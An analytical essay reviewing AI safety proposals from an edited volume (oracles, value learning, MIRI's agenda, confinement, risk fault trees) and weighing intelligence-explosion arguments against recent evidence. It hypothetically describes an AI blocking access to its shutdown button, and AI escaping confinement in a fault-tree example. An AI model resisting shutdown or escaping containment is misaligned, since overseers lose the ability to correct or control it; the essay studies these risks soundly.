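Some designs would make an AGI easier to control from outside. An "Oracle AI" would only answer questions, which leaves the decisions to humans. But its owners would be tempted to let it act, especially in fields such as finance and war, where waiting for a human means losing to a faster rival. Even if they only let it answer questions, people might follow its advice automatically.

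In value learning, the AGI starts with many hypotheses about what humans value and narrows them down by observing people. Designers therefore don't have to write a complete list of human values, which Sotala and Yampolskiy think nobody can do. But behaviour is a poor guide to values. For example, a drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Some researchers therefore want an AGI to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, but nobody has specified this exactly. The AGI would also have to behave safely while it was still learning.

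An alternative is to copy the mechanisms of the human mind closely enough that an AGI acquires human values much as people do. Such an AGI might be easier to build. However, humans often abuse power, a few argue for human extinction, and designs less like the human mind might outcompete a faithful copy.

For the short term, Sotala and Yampolskiy shortlist regulation, merging with machines, confinement and designs that are easier to control from outside. For the long term, they shortlist value learning and human-like architectures. The short-term measures would mostly give researchers time to work on the long-term ones. They admit that confinement and controllable designs would help only a careful team, because neither would stop others from building an unsafe AGI.

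### The MIRI research agenda

Soares and Fallenstein work on the long-term problem. They chose questions that researchers can make progress on now, that few others are studying, that matter for safety in particular, and that people could not safely leave to an AI.

Soares and Fallenstein justify starting with theory by an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal method of setting out every continuation as a branching tree and working backwards from the ends. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand the ideal know what their practical shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want an equivalent ideal for general intelligence. Their agenda has three parts.

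*Reliable agent design.* An AI needs a sound way to compare its options. Suppose a program plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose also that each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Standard causal reasoning treats the opponent's move as fixed, so defecting always scores higher (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and both copies defect and get 1. But identical programs can't choose differently, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. Nobody has a general theory that handles this. Such a theory would also have to cover an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

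*Tolerance of the designers' errors.* Soares and Fallenstein want an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Suppose the AI values finishing its task at 10. If it values being shut down at 0, it will try to keep people away from the button, and if it values shutdown at 12, it will try to get the button pressed. Armstrong's "utility indifference" adjusts these values so that the AI gains nothing by influencing whether the button is pressed. Soares and Fallenstein call this only a partial solution. One difficulty is that an indifferent AI has no reason to keep the button working.

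*Value specification.* An AI that learns values from examples may infer the wrong rule. If its trainers label many scenes of happy people as good and many of suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things should look happy. The AI might then build smiling mechanical dolls. Soares and Fallenstein want a method for finding the distinctions the examples leave open, so that the AI can ask about them.

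MIRI began to divide its effort before the book came out. Its *New paper* (2016) reported "substantial progress" on the agenda, including a breakthrough in reasoning about logical facts that one has not yet had time to work out, but also announced that about half of the institute's research time would go to a new agenda on machine learning. The chapter owes its title to this change. MIRI added the words "Agent Foundations" to tell the two agendas apart, as it explained in an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

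In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and put policy and communications ahead of research. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had "eliminated" its Agent Foundations team. Several former members applied for funding through a new network, but received relatively little, according to a comment under a MIRI (2024) newsletter. An employee discussing the MIRI (2025) fundraiser still called the team "a slam dunk at the time", but stressed that this was a personal opinion. The institute now publishes daily commentary on AI news and hopes, according to *Announcing* (MIRI, 2026), that coverage of jobs and privacy will make readers more willing to consider the long-term risks.

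MIRI has not called this agenda a mistake. In 2020 it said that a research push had "largely failed", but that was a separate, engineering-heavy programme from 2017. Its main complaint is that there is too little time, though it also admits that the field, MIRI included, has made little progress compared with what is needed. The objection to early work looks partly right. Developers train today's leading systems on data instead of writing out how they should decide, so there is no obvious place to insert a better decision theory. The shutdown button and the smiling dolls are still relevant because they concern what training rewards.

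### Mapping the routes to a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum borrow from risk analysis, which engineers use to work out how a nuclear reactor might fail. They map the events that could lead to a catastrophe and look for points where someone could intervene. One standard tool is the fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back to its causes. If the disaster requires several events together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several events is enough, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each does not happen and subtracts the result from one.

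Here is a small example with invented probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things:

- An AI becomes far more capable than people (20%).
- Its goals are unsafe, either because the designers specified them wrongly (40%) or because they changed as the AI modified itself (25%). The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 55%.
- Confinement fails, either because someone releases the AI on purpose (30%) or because the barriers fail (50%). The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%.

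If these are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.20 × 0.55 × 0.65, or about 7.2%. The tree also makes it possible to compare interventions.

| Intervention | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.2% |
| Halve the chance that a far more capable AI appears | 3.6% |
| Halve the chance that designers specify the wrong goals | 5.2% |
| Halve the chance that the barriers fail | 5.2% |
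| Halve the chances of both barrier failure and deliberate release | 4.0% |

Stronger barriers help less than one might expect, because they don't prevent deliberate release. The total also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. An AI with unsafe goals might try harder to get out, and if that raised the chance of confinement failing from 65% to 90%, the total would be 9.9%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a tree leaves out any route its author didn't think of. Still, two people who disagree about the total can use a tree to find which step they disagree about.

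### The shortlist in 2025 and 2026

Regulation has gone further than Sotala and Yampolskiy expected, since they thought rules aimed at AGI were unlikely in the near future. Goertzel and Pitt's "Sputnik" seems to have been ChatGPT. According to MIRI's 2024 update, its release helped make policymakers much more willing to discuss extinction. The European Union has applied rules to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and California passed a law on the most powerful models in September 2025.

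There is still no binding international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI (2026) wants one because it thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. The MIRI Technical Governance Team published the proposal in November 2025 and describes limits on the scale of AI training as its central measure. This resembles Branwen's point about chip factories, since very large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips. Sotala and Yampolskiy grouped Branwen's idea with the proposals to give up AGI, which they dismissed as unviable, but it now looks like one of the more practical ways to verify a treaty.

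The contributors discussed bans and treaties at length but said little about developers slowing down by choice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since reprinted a statement in which senior figures from the main Western laboratories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, though asking for such tools is not the same as pausing. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey cites Miller's point that each developer may reason that if it doesn't take a risk, a rival will take it first, which helps explain why a company might not want to pause alone.

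Sotala and Yampolskiy were right that owners would not keep an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, in that role. Companies first sold chatbots that answered questions and soon turned them into agents that write and run software. An agent can't do much of that work without access to files, websites and other programs, so strict confinement has become less practical too.

Merging has hardly begun, since nobody has uploaded a human mind. But according to MIRI's 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky would still rather enhance human intelligence first and let the enhanced humans work on alignment.

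Developers use something related to value learning, one of the long-term proposals, when they train models on people's judgments of which answers are better. But they combine it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns the most reward. Sotala and Yampolskiy called reinforcement learning unworkable for AGI because a system might behave well in every test and still act differently in a situation its trainers had not foreseen.

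## Doubts about speed, limits and dates, and the evidence since 2017

The faster AI can improve itself, the less time people would have to use any of these measures. Several of the book's contributors expected AI to progress more slowly or later than an intelligence explosion requires, and AI has changed enough since 2017 to test some of their reasons.

### Diminishing returns

In chapter 7, Majot and Yampolskiy argue that a self-improving AI may be less of a problem than some people fear, because its improvements would have diminishing returns. They also think an AI that tried to improve itself too aggressively might badly damage its own ability to think.

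*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the obstacles in more detail. One example is a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If it ran on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop improving. The total gain would be only about 24%.

But Yampolskiy uses this example for ordinary self-improvement, in which a program tunes itself but keeps its basic method. Recursive self-improvement would repeatedly replace the method, and he reports that in theory it would avoid diminishing returns. As of 2015, he knew of no software that could do it. The example therefore shows how self-improvement can stall, but not whether an AI that could invent new methods would stall too.

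Some of his other obstacles apply to that kind of AI too. It would have to test whether its successor was more intelligent than itself, and nobody knows how to measure intelligence above one's own level. Small bugs could build up over many generations until they spoiled the process. As the AI improved, its mind might also become too complex for it to analyse.

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney gives a mathematical argument that a program gains little information by improving itself. Anyone who has the first version can recreate version *n* by running the process *n* times. A complete description of version *n* therefore needs only the first version and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. A million rounds of improvement would add only about 20 bits. However, this limit applies to the program's information rather than its abilities. A short program can play superb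 chess if it has enough time to search, and real AI systems also learn from outside data.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He reasons that if a program can rewrite itself and then solve a problem, it could already solve the problem, because the rewriting was part of the solution. This argument proves too much, because it also implies that a child who will one day learn calculus can already do it.

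He doesn't think these limits make self-improving AI harmless. Present machines are probably very far from any ultimate limit, so an AI that stopped at one could still look superintelligent to us. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, likewise thinks small improvements at different levels of an AI, from hardware to code, could combine into a mild superintelligence, even though he expects diminishing returns at every level. Threefold gains at four independent levels would multiply to an 81-fold gain.

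### Three growth laws

How quickly returns diminish matters more than whether they do. Suppose a machine with intelligence *I* does all the work of improving itself, so that its rate of improvement depends only on *I*. The table compares three laws, under which intelligence rises by log₁₀ *I*, *I*/10 and *I*²/100 points a year. Intelligence starts at 10 in each case, so all three rates are initially one point a year.

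| Years | Rate proportional to log *I* | Rate proportional to *I* | Rate proportional to *I*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 9 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 27.2 | infinite |
| 50 | 90 | 1,484 | – |
| 100 | 197 | about 220,000 | – |

Under the first law, intelligence eventually grows roughly like *t* log *t*, which is only a little faster than linear. The second gives exponential growth. Under the third, intelligence is *I* = 10/(1 − *t*/10), which becomes infinite after ten years. The first two laws are hard to tell apart early on. They differ by only about 6% after five years, but by a factor of more than a thousand after a century.

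The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing in January 2018 for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, thought something like the first law quite plausible. He pointed to chess, where computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than thirty years but the programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, a much more intelligent machine would be only slightly better at designing its successor, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

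The conclusion from the chess example depends on the scale, though. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. The straight line on Felten's graph therefore becomes an exponential curve if the graph shows the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has shown which scale is right for measuring the ability to design AI.

Even the third law couldn't hold for ever. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. A step that always takes the same time, like building the factory in the earlier example of a speed explosion, prevents that. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, so change could still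 be very fast without a literal singularity.

### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines might approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

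Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. Better researchers don't change this, because the remaining problems are themselves harder.

Bottlenecks can also hold up an otherwise very fast process, as slow factory-building would hold up a speed explosion. Physical constraints such as heat and the size of atoms slow hardware down. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

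Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is about 8.3 billion this year.

Thorstad applies these doubts to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that a machine's skill at designing AI would always rise in proportion to its intelligence. Chalmers pointed to the large difference between what Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

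I think the best reply to Thorstad concerns the number of researchers.

Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, shows why. Research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies put much more labour and money into the work. If AIs become the researchers, every improvement in AI adds to the research effort.

A simple model makes the condition precise. Suppose AIs do all the research on fixed hardware, and doubling the efficiency of their software doubles the amount of research they do in a given time. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 78% more research than the last, so ideas are getting harder to find. But the AIs work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 11% less time. If *r* is 0.8,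 each doubling takes 19% longer than the last and there is no explosion.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which corresponds to an *r* above 1. This is a serious answer to Thorstad's point about ideas, but less convincing about bottlenecks, because they measured effort mainly by the number of human researchers, and AI research also uses huge amounts of computing power for experiments. Thorstad is also right that *r* could fall later, even if it is above 1 today.

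A second reply is that Thorstad is arguing against a very strong claim, that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. AI could become dangerous well before then, as Armstrong's committee of human-level AIs illustrates. Thorstad's critique therefore weakens the case for an intelligence explosion much more than the case for worrying about AI.

### Energy

In chapter 8, Peacock argues that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate climate change, the loss of species and technology's dependence on a healthy biosphere. He wants work on information technology to continue, but he doesn't think people can count on hypothetical advances in AI to solve their present ecological problems. He would rather encourage human ingenuity, which has a record of getting our species through such crises.

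This is good advice about not waiting for a rescue. How much it limits AI depends on how much energy AI needs, and the physical minimum is far below what current chips use. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Even if every operation erases a thousand bits, the physical limit would still allow efficiency to improve more than 200,000 times.

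Anders Sandberg, in *Energy requirements of the singularity*, extended the efficiency trend of the time and expected computers to reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, around 2048. Reversible computing could use less energy by not erasing information, but correcting errors would still take some. Sandberg also explains that no physical growth can stay exponential for ever, because even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time. But he thinks nobody knows how much energy a superintelligence would need. It might require enormous computations, or a few clever insights might let it run on modest hardware.

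Electricity supply is a much closer limit on computing than Landauer's limit. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (April 2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030, which is growth of roughly 15% a year. If growth continued at that rate, after about thirty years data centres would need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2024.

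The global share also does not show local shortages. Data centres used 4.4% of electricity in the United States in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and 22% of metered electricity in Ireland in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, which can delay new data centres but does much less to stop researchers from developing software that makes better use of existing ones.

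### Forecasting the date

Armstrong bases his low opinion of AI forecasts partly on a study he did with Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They examined 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were scattered over many decades, but more than a third fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, no matter when the forecaster made it. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed.

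Armstrong draws on the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to explain this. People develop reliable judgment when they get quick, clear feedback and can break a problem into parts. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AGI in twenty years may get one answer in a career. They also can't tell how many unsolved problems remain just from knowing how to build today's systems.

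The sample has a weakness, because people who announce dates in public may be unusually excited about AI. Surveys partly avoid this, but they haven't produced stable answers either. Grace and colleagues (January 2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. A nearly identical question, about automating every occupation, put the 50% date at 2116.

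Aaronson's "The Singularity Is Far" (2008), one of the posts in chapter 14, makes a more cautious claim than its title suggests. He accepted that people might build superintelligent machines within a century, but thought this was less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He also thought the possibility did not excuse neglecting war, poverty, disease or climate change.

Aaronson has since changed his mind about the pace. He went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, and in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he conceded that Kurzweil's method of extrapolating computing power had worked far better than he had expected. Armstrong doesn't seem to have withdrawn his findings. He had argued that forecasts are unreliable, so AGI could come early as well as late. His findings have held up fairly well, since the rapid progress of recent years surprised many experts too.

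### The pace of progress

The clearest recent evidence comes from the evaluator METR, which measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Progress on these tasks has not slowed down, as the best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

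Better algorithms account for much of the recent progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had typically assumed. This evidence weakens the argument that slower hardware growth must mean slower AI. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it could become the bottleneck.

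These figures don't determine *r*. A sixfold gain in a year is about 2.6 doublings. If research effort tripled each year, *r* would be about 1.6, enough for an explosion in the simple model. If effort grew tenfold, *r* would be about 0.8, which is too low. Which growth rate is closer to the truth depends largely on how one counts the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

AI is also taking over more of the research. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. It is harder to tell how much this speeds up a whole laboratory. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of their gains.

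According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an intelligence explosion would require that models can keep improving themselves and that each generation brings bigger improvements than the last. Automating most research tasks doesn't guarantee either condition, because the remaining tasks may limit how fast research goes.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is a good reason not to treat METR's 27 hours as a measure of all intellectual work. Their point about organisations is stronger for hospitals, courts and large companies than for an AI laboratory, which can adopt its own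 tools quickly and doesn't need the rest of society to change before it trains a better model.

If time horizons are taken at face value as a measure of intelligence, they rule out the first of the three growth laws, because they have grown at least exponentially. They also fit the third, the *I*² law, badly. METR's earlier data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, from about two seconds to an hour. The typical horizon since then has been roughly 200 times longer than in that earlier period. Under the *I*² law, the percentage growth rate should also have risen about 200 times, but it only doubled. The best simple description is growth slightly faster than exponential, although METR's change of tasks makes even that uncertain.

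However, these data describe progress without testing self-improvement, because human researchers did the work for most of the period and companies spent far more on it each year. The shape of the growth also depends on the choice of scale, and is nearly linear if intelligence is the logarithm of the time horizon. A better test would hold computing power and human effort steady while AIs did most of the research, and measure whether each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took more or less time than the one before.
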